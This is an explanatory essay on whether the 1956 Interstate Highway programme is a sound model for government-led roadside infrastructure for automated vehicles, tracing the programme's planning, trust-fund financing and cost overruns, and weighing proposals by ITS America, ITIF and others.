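# The Interstate Highway System as a model for government-led deployment of automated vehicles

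## The analogy and the argument behind it

The Interstate Highway System is the network of long-distance motorways that crosses the United States. Congress launched its construction with the Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1956. The federal government paid 90% of most costs, and the states built and owned the roads. Since the 1990s, officials, engineers and think tanks have proposed a second national programme on the same pattern, which would equip roads with sensors, radios and computers for automated vehicles.

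### Vehicles, radios and roadside sensors

An automated vehicle is one whose software performs the whole driving task, at least under stated conditions. The usual scale, from SAE International, an engineering standards body, has six levels. At Levels 0 to 2, a human drives, perhaps with help from automatic braking or lane-keeping, and must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, software drives under stated conditions, but a human must be ready to take over on request. Level 4 vehicles, such as robotaxis, don't need that human as long as they stay within their conditions, which might be one city in ordinary weather. A Level 5 vehicle can drive anywhere a human could. A trip is driverless when no human driver is on board.

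V2X ("vehicle-to-everything") means direct radio messages between vehicles, roadside equipment and other road users. It includes V2V, between vehicles, and V2I, between vehicles and infrastructure. V2I uses roadside units, radios that might transmit the timing of a traffic light to approaching cars. Some people use V2X more loosely. In *The Need for Speed*, her Senate testimony as head of the advocacy group ITS America, Chace (2026) also counted warnings that reach drivers through mobile networks and the cloud. The difference affects cost because phone companies have already built the mobile networks, but someone still has to install most of the roadside units. A federal plan aimed to have V2X on 20% of highways by 2032, according to American Infrastructure's *DOT Calls for Wireless Vehicle Tech on National Highways*.

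A roadside sensing station uses cameras, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and a computer to detect road users and report them to vehicles. Axios' *First look* (2024) described a pilot on three miles of the I-94 motorway in Michigan, where the company Cavnue had installed poles every 200 metres, each with cameras, a computer and communications gear. The software detects hazards such as a stalled car, an animal or a pool of rainwater and alerts the state's transportation department and connected vehicles. Cavnue hoped to serve dedicated lanes along 40 miles between Detroit and Ann Arbor, and to inform vehicles about the road a mile or two ahead, beyond the reach of their own sensors. Covering the 49,000 miles of Interstates at the same spacing would take nearly 400,000 poles.

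Cooperative driving is automated driving that uses information or instructions from roadside equipment or other vehicles. Vehicle-only driving relies on the vehicle's own sensors, maps and computers and needs no special roadside equipment. A footnote in the National Academies' *Renewing the National Commitment to the Interstate Highway System* (2019) distinguishes connection from automation. A car with a human driver can receive vehicle-to-everything (V2X) warnings, and an automated car can operate without them. Most developers have chosen vehicle-only driving. In 2021 they were largely assuming that they would get no help from infrastructure beyond satellite positioning, according to the Potomac Institute's *Autonomous Vehicles*.

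### Who has drawn the analogy

Federico Peña, President Clinton's Secretary of Transportation, presented an early and full version of the analogy to the Transportation Research Board in Washington on 10 January 1996. In *Intelligent transportation infrastructure*, Pena (1996) argued that the Interstates existed because "this country set a goal" and put manpower and money behind it. He set a new goal of giving 75 of the largest metropolitan areas a complete "Intelligent Transportation Infrastructure" within ten years. The full text from the U.S. Department of Transportation (1996) lists nine components, including adaptive traffic signals, electronic tolls and traveller information, but none is for vehicles that drive themselves.

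Peña put the cost at $10 billion for 50 cities. He said this would provide two-thirds of the extra capacity those cities needed, and that supplying all of it with new roads would cost $150 billion. Two-thirds of that is $100 billion, so his plan would cost a tenth as much as new roads if his capacity estimate was right. He asked for no new federal fund. States could spend their existing federal aid on the equipment, and he wanted private partners too, because "Road building is not a government monopoly anymore."

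In *Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2010), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, credited the federal government with setting a vision for the Interstates, developing standards, laying out routes and funding construction. ITIF wanted the Department of Transportation to do the same for digital systems. ITIF's *From Concrete to Chips* (2015), which included automated vehicles in the plan, proposed spending at least 5% of the Highway Trust Fund money that goes to the states, or about $2.5 billion, on digital projects. The fund is the federal account that receives fuel and vehicle taxes for spending on roads. Although the plan invoked the 1956 Interstate program, ITIF also wanted Congress to cut the federal share of non-toll projects from 80% to 60%, to encourage tolling.

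The Computing Community Consortium, a group of American computing researchers, published two relevant papers in 2017. In *A National Research Agenda for Intelligent Infrastructure*, Mynatt, Clark and colleagues (2017) called for sensors and computing in public works of every kind, from roads to power grids. They wrote that "Federal action, like the Federal Aid Highway Act, is needed" to start a project of that scale, and they wanted a coordinated research agenda alongside the investment. In *MOBILITY21*, Mangharam, Reyerson and colleagues (2017) proposed a "Smart Rebuild" of the Interstates themselves, which would fix bottlenecks, bring bridges up to modern standards and add whatever equipment connected and automated vehicles needed.

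The National Academies study is mainly concerned with the foundations under the pavement, and has even less to do with copying the 1956 programme for a new purpose. Most of the system still sits on its original foundations, and rebuilding all of it within 20 years would mean rebuilding more than 2,400 miles a year. The study treats connected and automated vehicles as a development that could make the job easier and improve safety, but could also bring new safety risks and openings for cyberattack.

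Kelley, Kockelman and Wang (2021) mentioned Eisenhower's system in only one sentence of *Integrating Automated Vehicles with 5G Networks to Realize the Future of Transportation*, writing that it had been "relatively stagnant" since he established it. Yet their memo, written for the Day One Project, a platform for science policy proposals, is the most directly concerned with automated vehicles. They argued that the highest level of automation requires vehicles to connect to 5G mobile networks and through them to the road. They called for pilot zones, a research consortium, safety research and a federal corps of engineers and computer scientists. Contractors would then bid for large grants to extend 5G road coverage to three-quarters of the country, which they estimated would cost $200 billion.

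Others have used the comparison more casually, or as criticism. In AI Podcast's *Kai-Fu Lee* (2019), the investor Kai-Fu Lee suggested that historians should study how Eisenhower found the resources for the highways. The journalist David Dayen criticised a proposal for reserved self-driving lanes by likening it to Eisenhower-era construction, and wrote that the companies wanted public roads as "a massive subsidy for their business model". Electronic Design, which reported the dispute, replied that highways had always subsidised carmakers.

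The comparison came back in 2026, when the 1956 highway act turned 70 and the current federal road spending act was due to expire. In its proposals for the next act, ITS America called the Interstates part of a legacy that this century should match, and asked for "greater federal leadership". It complained that technology-specific deployment programmes had made up only 0.10% of surface transportation funds in the 2021 infrastructure act. American Affairs' *Build Like Ike* (2026) also took the 1956 act as a model for Congress, but for a programme to modernise cement, concrete and asphalt.

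The Department of Transportation had a programme, Connected Corridors, to "digitize" the Interstates. Ten states had joined by June, and the first task was to share data on lane closures across state lines, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *DOT’s Vision for AI-Powered Digital Corridors for Interstate Travel* (2026). The programme is modest so far, with $10 million for corridor development plus $200,000 for each participating state. (The article puts the states' total at $20 million, but ten states at that rate make $2 million.) The 1956 act authorised $25 billion over twelve years, in the dollars of the day. *Duffy says 'Corridors of Commerce' will transform highways into multi-use arteries* (Guthrie, 2026) reports that Secretary Sean Duffy added an initiative called "America's Great Corridors of Commerce" in August.

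### Inspiration, funding template or evidence

People who invoke Eisenhower may be making any of three claims, and they often slide from one to another.

Some people cite the Interstates only as inspiration, arguing that the country once did something large and can do so again. Hopper, who led ITS America in 2017, called the present challenge "not unlike" the one 60 years earlier, when crews were pouring concrete for Interstates and airports. This use of the analogy does not depend on how the roads came about. Peña went straight from Eisenhower to Kennedy and the Moon landing, which supported his point equally well.

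Anyone who uses the Interstate programme as a funding template ought to propose earmarked federal money, formula funding (a rule in law that divides the money among the states) and a high federal share. The proposals follow this template less closely than their language suggests. Peña relied on aid that the states already received, ITIF wanted part of the existing trust fund, and Kelley and colleagues wanted competitive grants. None of these plans combines a new earmarked tax with a 90% federal share, the combination that made the 1956 programme unusual.

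The boldest use of the analogy treats the Interstates as evidence that government leadership works and would therefore work again. ITIF used it this way in 2010 ("like then, the federal government took the lead"), as do Mynatt and colleagues when they appeal to the Highway Act. This is a claim about cause and effect, so facts about the old roads and the new equipment can support or weaken it.

### The five premises

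The advocates rarely spell out the reasoning behind that last claim. Assembled from what they wrote, it runs as follows.

1. The Interstate programme succeeded because of its design: a national plan, earmarked federal money, uniform standards, and construction and ownership by the states.
2. Automated vehicles need roadside systems, or gain much from them.
3. Without government, companies and local authorities will build too little.
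4. Government can choose technology that stays useful.
5. Government can pay for, own and maintain the network.

The conclusion is that the federal government should lead a national programme of roadside systems on the Interstate model.

Even admirers of the Interstates disagree about why they succeeded. Peña credited a national goal with money behind it, and ITIF credited federal vision, standards, routes and funding. American Affairs argued that the programme succeeded because it was defence and industrial policy as well as transport policy. If the Cold War defence case was the main reason, a new programme could copy the trust fund and still lack what made the Interstates succeed.

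Kelley and colleagues made the strong claim that full automation *requires* connected roads. They were writing about Level 5, so a robotaxi that works in one city does not refute them. It does show that useful service can start without such roads. The Potomac Institute noted that in 2021 Waymo was already carrying passengers in Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat. In June 2026 Chace, who favours federal spending on roadside technology, told senators that the question was no longer whether automated vehicles would work. Lee made a weaker claim, telling the AI Podcast that infrastructure would "accelerate the day" of full automation. Under the weaker claim, the equipment has to justify its cost by how much it improves safety, speeds up deployment or smooths traffic for vehicles that can already drive.

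The reason to expect too little investment is a coordination failure, in which every party would gain if all invested but none invests first. Carmakers gain little from fitting V2X radios if few roads have units that can communicate with them, and states gain little from installing those units if few cars have radios. Kelley and colleagues called this the "chicken or egg" problem and expected that public roadside equipment would give companies a natural incentive to put connected vehicles on the road. The Miller Center, a public affairs institute at the University of Virginia, pointed to the same problem in digital infrastructure generally, along with the need for systems to work across boundaries. For roads, state highway officials called federal investment "critical to ensuring the interoperability" of the technology, according to the AASHTO Journal's *AASHTO Comments on USDOT’s Digital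 Infrastructure Plan* (2026).

A coordination failure would lead to low investment in roadside equipment, but investment would also be low if the equipment were not worth its price. Low investment therefore supports the case for government involvement only if separate evidence shows that roadside systems are valuable enough to build.

The danger for the fourth premise is lock-in, where an early technical choice becomes too expensive to replace. ITIF saw this as a reason for federal coordination, since states acting alone might lock themselves into poor, incompatible systems. But a national programme can lock every state into the same poor choice, and a plan that names 5G, as the Day One memo does, ties the road to one generation of mobile network. Future needs were hard to forecast even for conventional highways. The 1956 programme required states to design for the traffic of 1975, but the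 National Academies found that planners did not foresee how much traffic would grow. Miles driven rose 120% over those years, while the population rose 30%.

The federal fuel tax, which has helped fund the Interstates since 1956, has weakened as a source of money. Writing in The Washington Times (2017), Greg Winfree and Ginger Goodin of the Texas A&M Transportation Institute pointed out that Congress had last raised the tax in 1993 and had never indexed it to inflation, and that electric and more efficient cars were eroding its revenue further. They also looked back to the Interstates, but drew a more modest lesson, that the pioneers had much to learn as they went.

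The argument needs all five premises, so it is more likely to fail than any one of them. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance of being true, and treated them as independent, would give all five together about a 33% chance. But the last four could justify *some* form of government leadership even if nobody had built an Interstate. Government might set a standard, require radios in new cars or pay for equipment at dangerous junctions. The Interstate premise adds a reason to prefer one particular form, and it is the only premise that rests mainly on the history of the 1950s.

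### What makes an argument from analogy strong

An argument from analogy starts with a case whose outcome is known, finds features that a new case shares with it, and infers a similar outcome. The strength of the inference depends mainly on whether the features that produced the old outcome are present in the new case, not on how many features the cases share. Interstates and roadside systems both run along roads and cross state lines, but that resemblance supports the argument only to the extent that crossing state lines was part of why federal planning worked.

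By 1955 nearly seven in ten American families owned a car, so the interstates had users who paid fuel tax from the first day. A roadside network for automated vehicles would be built before most vehicles could use it. This difference is serious if existing drivers were what made the 1956 programme affordable and popular. An advocate can reply that the lack of users is a sign of a coordination failure, which public money is meant to solve. That reply works if carmakers respond once the equipment is in place, but we cannot learn from the 1950s whether they would.

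A single success is also weak evidence for a general rule, so other programmes matter too, including ones that failed and ones in other countries. A different comparison may fit better, and critics of smart roads often prefer the internet. A Forbes article headed "A Dumb Highway Is Better", quoted by the car website The Autopian, called for "smart cars on stupid roads" on the grounds that the internet had spread by keeping the network simple and leaving invention to the devices at its edges. The internet and the Interstates are both shared networks that changed the country, but they suggest opposite approaches to the road. The choice between them depends on how much a vehicle gains from a road that can sense and compute, and how quickly that equipment goes out of date.

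## How the Interstate system was planned, paid for and built

*Highway Assistance Programs*, a history written for the Congressional Budget Office (Wheeler, 1978), traces most of the rules behind the Interstates to the Federal-Aid Road Act of 1916. Under that act, the federal government paid half the cost of approved roads in states that had a highway department to build, own and maintain them. A formula based on area, population and miles of postal route divided the money among the states. Congress had tried something similar in 1912 with a one-third federal share, but few states raised the other two-thirds, and very little was built.

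The 1916 act did not require the roads to connect. A 1921 act made each state designate a network and gave preference to projects that would complete it. In 1921 and 1922 Congress allowed the Secretary of Agriculture, who then ran the programme, to commit the government to paying for a road by approving it, before Congress had appropriated the money. In 1932 Congress introduced a federal fuel tax of one cent a gallon. The proceeds went into the general budget, but Congress already treated them roughly as road money. From 1932 to 1939 it authorised $2.0 billion for highways, while the government collected $1.6 billion in taxes on fuel and oil.

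### A network on paper

In 1938 Congress asked the Bureau of Public Roads, the federal highway agency, to study a network of six toll superhighways. The Bureau advised against the toll network in 1939 because tolls on most segments would not have repaid the bonds, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Interstate FAQ*. It proposed 26,700 miles of free roads instead.

The Futurama exhibit at that year's World's Fair in New York showed visitors a grander version. Weingroff's *Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1956* describes it as a model of the roads imagined for 1960, in which radio beams kept cars a safe distance apart on 14-lane highways. The idea of automated spacing on motorways is therefore older than the Interstate programme. The technology was not yet available, and the Bureau's engineers went on planning ordinary roads.

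The Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1944 authorised a "National System of Interstate Highways" of up to 40,000 miles. *Partisanship and Permanence*, a scholarly history of the legislation, notes that the act mandated the system but did not fund it. Working from the states' proposals, the Bureau had designated 37,681 miles of routes by August 1947 and reserved the remaining 2,319 miles for cities.

For the next nine years the states built little of it, mostly for financial reasons. The federal government still paid 50% of the cost, as it did for any other main road, so a state got no extra federal money for choosing an Interstate over a road that its own voters used every day. Many states did not want to divert money from local needs, Weingroff writes, and others complained that the design standards were too high. Some populous states gave up on federal aid and authorised toll roads in the same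 corridors. The Korean War then turned the highway programme towards military needs.

Congress first set money aside for the system in 1952, at $25 million a year, or about $660 for each planned mile. States had to match it dollar for dollar. When Eisenhower took office in January 1953, the states had improved about 6,400 miles, at a cost of $955 million, and only 24% of the system was adequate for the traffic it already carried. The 1954 highway act raised the annual sum to $175 million and the federal share to 60%. In 1955, Eisenhower told Congress that, at the current rate, the network would not reach even a reasonable standard in half a century.

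This history suggests that a national goal was not enough. By 1947 the country had a goal, a map and design standards, but it still lacked most of the roads in 1956.

### Tolls, bonds or taxes

Eisenhower made his own proposal in July 1954, in a speech to the state governors that Vice President Nixon delivered for him. He proposed $50 billion of road building over ten years, on top of existing federal aid. This surprised the governors, who had been discussing how to persuade Washington to stop taxing fuel so that the states could collect the money themselves.

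Eisenhower asked Lucius Clay, a retired general, to lead a committee on how to pay for the highways. Its other members were the heads of an engineering firm, a bank, a machinery manufacturer and the Teamsters union. An engineer from the Bureau supplied the data. The Clay Committee reported in January 1955 that the country's roads of all kinds needed $101 billion over ten years, but that existing taxes and other sources would provide only $47 billion. It put the cost of the Interstates at $27 billion and wanted the federal government to pay about 90% of that.

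The committee defended this 90% share by arguing that the system served mainly national purposes. But it seems to have based the figure more on what the states would accept than on any estimate of how much of the benefit was national. Wheeler says it wanted the states to keep paying roughly what they would have paid to match the 1954 money. According to Weingroff, in *Original Intent*, the governors had asked for much the same thing, a limit of about $140 million a year on the states' contribution.

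Tolls would have spared Congress from raising taxes, but the committee rejected them as the main source of money. According to Wheeler, tolls apparently could not have covered the cost of 10 to 20% of the mileage, a far smaller share than the Bureau's 1939 finding would suggest. Even by Wheeler's estimate, relying on tolls would have left gaps in a network whose value depended on being connected.

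The committee chose to raise the money through bonds. A new Federal Highway Corporation would borrow it, spend it over ten years and repay it over about thirty from the existing two-cent fuel tax. Growing traffic would increase the tax revenue, so nobody would have to vote for a tax increase. Weingroff gives the sum as $25 billion, while the Eno Center for Transportation's *Federal Highway Policy Under President Eisenhower, 1955-1956* gives it as $20.2 billion.

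Harry Byrd, the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, led the opposition. He objected that the $11.5 billion in interest, by his calculation 55% of the bond issue, would "never build a foot of road". Repayments would also use fuel tax revenue for 22 years after the construction money had been spent. The corporation's debt would not officially count as federal debt, although Congress would almost certainly not have let it default. Byrd said the same method could abolish the whole national debt.

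There was still a reasonable case for borrowing. Roads last for decades, so bonds would have let later drivers pay for some of what they used. Albert Cobo, the mayor of Detroit, testified that people would rather pay the interest than wait thirty years or more for the roads. Congress rejected bonds, but not because anyone had shown that they would fail. A modern programme that borrowed would depart from the 1956 design but would not necessarily be unsound.

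Congress voted on several rival plans before it passed one.

| Date | Chamber | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 May 1955 | Senate | Clay plan, with bonds | Defeated, 31–60 |
| 25 May 1955 | Senate | Gore bill: five years, 75% federal share, no new taxes | Passed by voice vote |
| 27 July 1955 | House | Clay plan, with bonds | Defeated, 193–221 |
| 27 July 1955 | House | Fallon bill: 12 years, 90% federal share, higher taxes | Defeated, 123–292 |
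| 27 April 1956 | House | Revised Fallon bill, with new taxes and a trust fund | Passed, 388–19 |
| 29 May 1956 | Senate | Its own version of that bill | Passed by voice vote |
| 26 June 1956 | Senate | Final compromise | Passed, 89–1 |
| 26 June 1956 | House | Final compromise | Passed by voice vote |

The 1955 and 1956 Fallon bills, named after the Maryland congressman who chaired the House roads subcommittee, would have spent almost the same amount and raised roughly the same amount in new taxes, but the second received 265 more votes. The first version of the 1955 bill would have tripled the tax on diesel and sharply increased the tax on truck tyres. Truckers, oil companies and tyre makers flooded Congress with letters and telegrams. The committee softened the taxes, but the bill failed. In 1956 Hale Boggs of Louisiana wrote a new tax package that taxed diesel at the same rate as petrol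 and spread the burden more widely.

Drivers and truckers also gained a guarantee that their taxes would go into a Highway Trust Fund that paid only for federal-aid highways. The fund made the tax acceptable to them. The Eno Center traces the idea to a draft by Treasury staff in February 1956. Wheeler thinks the mayor of Cincinnati may have influenced it by telling Congress that Ohio already kept its fuel taxes in such a fund. The Treasury Secretary, George Humphrey, had objected to "earmarking" while recommending something almost identical.

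City politics probably helped too. In September 1955 the Bureau allocated the reserved urban mileage and sent every member of Congress a yellow-covered book with maps of the routes planned for 100 urban areas. The maps showed members from the cities which routes they would get.

### The 1956 settlement

Eisenhower signed the act on 29 June 1956. It authorised $24.8 billion for the Interstates over 13 fiscal years, 1957 to 1969, on top of the $175 million that Congress had already provided for 1957. According to the Eno Center, the $24.8 billion equalled 5.6% of gross domestic product, and total federal spending in the fiscal year then ending was $70.6 billion. The annual sums began at $1 billion, stayed at $2.2 billion from 1960 to 1967 and then tapered off. The act also raised the limit on the system's length by 1,000 miles, to 41,000, but left the extra miles out of the cost estimates.

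To pay for this, Congress raised the fuel tax from two cents a gallon to three. It also raised the taxes on tyres and on new trucks and buses, and introduced an annual charge on vehicles over 26,000 pounds. Fuel taxes provided 89% of the fund's income in 1957. Revenue from the 10% tax on new cars still went to the general budget, for reasons Wheeler considers political. The fund was to run for 16 years, three years longer than the authorisations, because contractors' bills would keep arriving after Congress had released the last of the money.

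The House had intended the fund to balance over those 16 years, with Treasury loans covering deficits in the middle. Humphrey wrote privately to Byrd asking him to stop this, and Byrd added a stricter rule. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amend Federal-Aid Road Act and Revenue Code* described the rule as making the plan "truly a pay-as-you-build program". Under the rule, the Treasury had to estimate each year whether the fund could cover the coming bills. If it could not, the Secretary of Commerce had to cut every state's Interstate money by the same percentage, and the states would get the withheld money back if revenue recovered.

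This caution caused delay, and Congress had been warned that it would. In June 1956 the Bureau projected that the rule would push $3.8 billion of spending from the 1960s into the 1970s. The shortage came early, and by 1958 officials expected the fund to support only about $1.6 billion of the $2.2 billion authorised for 1960, so each state would have received about 73% of what it had planned for. The Eno Center for Transportation's *The First Time the Highway Trust Fund Went Broke* recounts that a Treasury official had already warned his Secretary in a memo that "some year soon" the money might not be enough.

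Congress responded to a recession by suspending Byrd's pay-as-you-go rule for 1959 and 1960 and authorising more spending. The fund then headed for a deficit, and in 1959 Congress raised the fuel tax to four cents. The rule therefore constrained Congress only loosely, but it did force a decision about taxes within three years, which Clay's bonds might have delayed for decades.

Wheeler calls the trust fund "simply an accounting device", which is legally correct because a later Congress could change the taxes, the permitted uses of the money or the fund itself. In practice, the fund let states start long projects with some confidence that the money would still be there at the end.

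### Defence, jobs and traffic

The act renamed the network the "National System of Interstate and Defense Highways", citing its "primary importance to the national defense" (National Archives, *National Interstate and Defense Highways Act (1956)*). Eisenhower had crossed the country with an army convoy in 1919, which took 62 days, and had seen the German autobahns during the Second World War. The Clay Committee added a civil defence argument. Federal policy assumed that at least 70 million people would have to leave the cities if an atomic attack threatened, and the existing roads could not carry them.

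The House votes suggest that defence played a smaller role in the Interstate programme than some accounts give it. Some people have concluded that the Interstates were mainly a military project, and American Affairs credited the programme's success partly to its being defence policy. But Fallon had already put "Defense" into the system's name in his 1955 bill, and the House defeated that bill by more than two to one. Nine months later, it passed the successor bill almost unanimously. Defence cannot explain the change, because the name and the Soviet threat were the same both times, but the new taxes, the trust fund and perhaps the urban maps can.

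Military value also had little effect on the rules for spending the money. Congress divided the money among the states based on the cost of finishing each state's roads, and required the states to design for forecast civilian traffic. The Defense Department even objected to the minimum clearance under bridges over the road, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Interstate Frequently Asked Questions*.

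The everyday reasons for building the system were stronger. Traffic had outgrown roads that the country had neglected during the war, and nearly 40,000 people a year were dying on them. The Clay Committee noted that controlled-access highways had a quarter to a half the death rate of older roads. The governors put the direct cost of bad roads at $3 billion a year. When senators asked the mayor of Kansas City about evacuation, he answered that his city needed the new roads every day.

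Eisenhower may also have had a less public economic motive. His biographer Stephen Ambrose, whom Weingroff quotes, reports that the President wanted to speed up or slow down construction to steady employment. Eisenhower's adviser Gabriel Hauge called this "the fundamental purpose of the plan in the initial instance". But this is one adviser's description of a conversation in November 1955, 16 months after the governors' speech, so it is weak evidence of why Eisenhower began. The system also proved poorly suited to steadying employment, because projects took years and the trust fund limited spending in bad times. The 1958 recession ended before the extra money could have any effect.

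Defence probably helped make the need for the roads uncontroversial, and it gave Congress a national reason to pay most of the cost. But for anyone who wants to copy the programme, it matters more that almost everyone already wanted the roads. Weingroff writes that in 1955 the only controversial issue was how to pay for them.

### How the money reached the road

Each project started from the national map of routes, which state highway departments had chosen jointly under the 1944 act and the Bureau had approved. The state still had to decide exactly where the road would run. If it would pass through or around a town, the state had to hold or at least offer a public hearing and certify that it had considered the economic effects.

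Congress then had to divide each year's money among the states. For the first three years it kept the 1954 formula, which worked out at two-thirds population, one-sixth land area and one-sixth miles of rural mail route. From 1960 it used the estimated cost of completing the system:

*state's share = national sum for the year × (cost to complete the state's Interstates ÷ cost to complete all Interstates)*

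A state that needed $500 million of the remaining $25 billion would therefore get 2% of the year's money, or $44 million in a year when Congress provided $2.2 billion. The purpose was for every state to finish at about the same time. Under the old formula, a large state with cheap rural roads might have finished early while a crowded one ran out of money halfway through a city. The Secretary of Commerce had to revise the estimates with the states at intervals and get Congress's approval before using them.

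This formula gave states an incentive to raise their estimates, since a higher estimate brought more money. The Senate worried that the states' estimates would be erratic and potentially unfair, and the three-year delay was a compromise. Common standards and federal review offered some protection. The states' 10% share offered a little more, but a state that added $1 million to a project would pay only $100,000 of the increase.

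The 90% federal share let states build far more road with their own money. A million dollars of state money bought $2 million of road at the old 50% rate, $2.5 million at the 1954 rate of 60%, and $10 million at 90%. States with a lot of untaxed federal or Indian land got a slightly larger federal share, up to 95%. The House of Representatives' *Federal-Aid Highway and Highway Revenue Acts of 1956* (1956), the report that set out the final compromise, shows that the negotiators foresaw that some states might deliberately let their unused 60% money expire in order to spend 90% money instead. The Secretary was to make sure they didn't.

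Contract authority, the power to commit money before Congress appropriates it, let the states plan ahead. Once a state had received its apportionment (its share of the year's money), it could sign an agreement for a particular project that bound the federal government to pay. Congress later appropriated the money to cover what the government already owed. A state could commit each year's money until two years after that fiscal year ended, and anything it had not committed by then went to the other states.

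In remarks reproduced by the Federal Highway Administration, one member of the House committee said that witnesses had wanted Congress to authorise the whole programme at once because they feared "inefficient and expensive build-ups and let-downs" if it approved only the first instalment. Congress continued to fund other federal highway programmes two years at a time.

In return for the money, the states accepted common rules. The Secretary drew up design standards with the state highway departments and had to apply them uniformly. States needed permission to add entrances or exits, and could not allow petrol stations on Interstate land. A state could lose its money if it let oversized trucks use the system, although any truck that was legal in that state on 1 July 1956 could continue to use it. At first, quiet stretches could have two lanes and even level crossings, but in 1966 Congress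 required at least four lanes everywhere.

The states bought the land, hired private contractors through competitive bids to build the roads, and owned the finished roads and were responsible for their upkeep. If a state lacked the legal power to buy land quickly enough, the federal government could buy it on the state's behalf and then transfer the title. Contractors had to pay at least the prevailing local wage, a condition that Congress had not previously attached to federal-aid roads.

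### A $10 million project

Suppose the state with the $44 million apportionment wants to build a $10 million stretch on its approved route. Its engineers choose the exact line, hold a hearing in the nearest town and draw up plans. The Bureau checks them against the national standards and approves the project. The two sides sign an agreement that commits $9 million of federal money, although the federal government has not yet paid any of it. The commitment leaves the state with $35 million for other Interstate projects that year.

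The state spends $2 million on land and awards an $8 million construction contract. When the contractor finishes the first $1 million of work, a state engineer inspects it and the state pays the bill. The state then sends a claim to the Bureau and gets $900,000 back from the Highway Trust Fund, so it contributes $100,000 itself. It is repaid $1.8 million for the land in the same way.

A state that had to pay every bill in full and then wait to be reimbursed for 90% of it might run short of cash, so the Secretary could advance some of the federal share. The negotiators did not want the advance to exceed a quarter of the state's apportionment for the year, or $11 million here. A state that had already committed all its federal money could also build with its own funds and claim the 90% from a later year's apportionment, as long as it had followed the federal rules from the start.

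If the work costs $9.5 million, the federal share falls to $8.55 million, and the state can use the remaining $450,000 on another Interstate project. If the cost rises to $11 million and the Bureau agrees to the change, the state needs $9.9 million from its apportionment and $1.1 million of its own money. After a final inspection, the state owns the road and pays for all of its upkeep.

Drivers would have had to buy 300 million gallons of fuel, at a tax of three cents a gallon, to supply the original $9 million, and most of that fuel would have been for journeys on other roads. The fund could draw on traffic across the whole country, including areas that had no Interstate yet.

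The states could start quickly because they already knew almost all of this procedure. According to Weingroff's *The Greatest Decade 1956-1966*, Missouri's highway commission awarded a $1.1 million paving contract on 2 August 1956, less than five weeks after Eisenhower signed the act.

### Turnpikes and rural electricity

The United States had other ways to build networks. To build a turnpike, such as the one Pennsylvania opened in 1940, a public authority sells bonds and repays investors from tolls. The drivers who use the road pay for it, and the tolls can later cover its upkeep. Investors also assess the plan before construction, because they lose money if too few drivers use the road.

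A busy turnpike between two large cities can repay its bonds from tolls, but a road across an empty state may not, even if long-distance drivers need it. Requiring each road to repay its own bonds therefore works against a complete network. The trust fund pooled revenue from busy and quiet roads, so it could pay for both. The 1956 act still let the Secretary add a toll road to the system if it met the standards and filled a place on an approved route, which avoided the expense of building a free road beside it. But federal highway money could not pay for the toll road itself.

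The federal government financed rural electrification with loans. In the mid-1930s only about one American farm in ten had electricity, because private utilities saw little profit in running lines to scattered customers. The Rural Electrification Administration, which Roosevelt created in 1935, lent money mainly to cooperatives owned by their customers. The cooperatives built and ran the lines and repaid the loans from their members' electricity bills.

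This design gave local owners a reason to control costs, and Washington got most of its money back. It required no earmarked tax or 90% grant, but it did depend on customers who would pay a regular bill. For the Interstates, the only such bill was the fuel tax.

### The parts of the Interstate model

The parts of the Interstate model came into place at different times, and they can be separated. Clay's plan combined the same map and a 90% federal share with bonds. Gore's bill offered a 75% federal share for five years and left the taxes for later. The table divides the model into smaller parts and gives the date when Congress or the Bureau first put each one in place.

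| Part | How it worked under the 1956 act | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| State delivery | States built, owned and maintained the roads | 1916 |
| Formula funding | A rule in law divided the money, from 1960 by cost to complete | 1916; cost rule 1956 |
| Contract authority | Federal approval of a project created a debt before any appropriation | 1921–22 |
| National plan | A fixed map showed what the programme had to finish | 1944–47 |
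| Uniform standards | Every state designed for 1975 traffic and limited access | First version 1945; uniform rule 1956 |
| High federal share | Washington paid 90% of most projects | 50% in 1916; 60% in 1954; 90% in 1956 |
| Long authorisation | One law set annual sums for 13 years | 1956 |
| Earmarked user taxes | Fuel and vehicle taxes went into the Highway Trust Fund | Fuel tax 1932; fund 1956 |
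| Pay-as-you-go rule | Forecast shortages in the fund cut every state's Interstate money | 1956 |

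## What the Interstate programme achieved and what it cost

The states built almost all of the network that Congress approved in 1956, and economists who have valued it put its yearly benefits well above its yearly cost. But construction took more than 40 years instead of the planned 13, and cost the federal government 2.6 times as much as planned, adjusted for inflation. The highways also damaged many of the city neighbourhoods they passed through. An assessment of the programme's design should consider how much it contributed to the expense and damage as well as to the success.

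### The bill and the timetable

Congress worked from an estimate of $27.2 billion, of which the federal government would pay about $25 billion. The Bureau of Public Roads had costed 37,700 miles at 1954 prices, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Target*. The Clay Committee added $4 billion for city routes and noted that this would not meet all the cities' needs. The Federal Highway Administration writes that all sides "lost sight of the limitations of the estimate" during the debates of 1955 and 1956.

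The official cost estimate then rose for more than thirty years. The table gives some of the estimates that the Federal Highway Administration lists, not adjusted for inflation.

| Year of estimate | Total, $ billion | Federal part, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 27.2 | about 25 |
| 1958 | 37.6 | 34.0 |
| 1965 | 46.8 | 42.0 |
| 1970 | 69.9 | 62.5 |
| 1975 | 89.2 | 79.5 |
| 1981 | 133.9 | 119.7 |
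| 1981, revised | 119.0 | 106.2 |
| 1991 | 128.9 | 114.3 |

The fall in 1981 did not come from cheaper roads. Congress had redefined what counted as a finished system.

In cash, the federal bill came to 4.6 times the original figure. Brooks and Liscow (2021), in *Infrastructure Costs*, converted the sums into 2016 dollars and got $192 billion expected and $504 billion spent, or 2.6 times as much. Inflation therefore explains a factor of about 1.74. The system also grew from the 37,700 miles in the estimate to 42,793, a factor of 1.14. The rest is growth in the real cost of a mile:

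*4.6 (cash) ≈ 1.74 (inflation) × 1.14 (extra miles) × 2.31 (real cost per mile)*

This split is rough, partly because many of the extra miles were in cities, where roads cost more. Still, the real cost per mile is clearly the largest of the three factors.

The cost estimate was too low from the start. It came to about $5 million of federal money a mile in 2016 dollars, but the miles that opened between 1958 and 1963 cost about $8.5 million each. Those miles opened before most of the protests and lawsuits that people often blame for the overrun.

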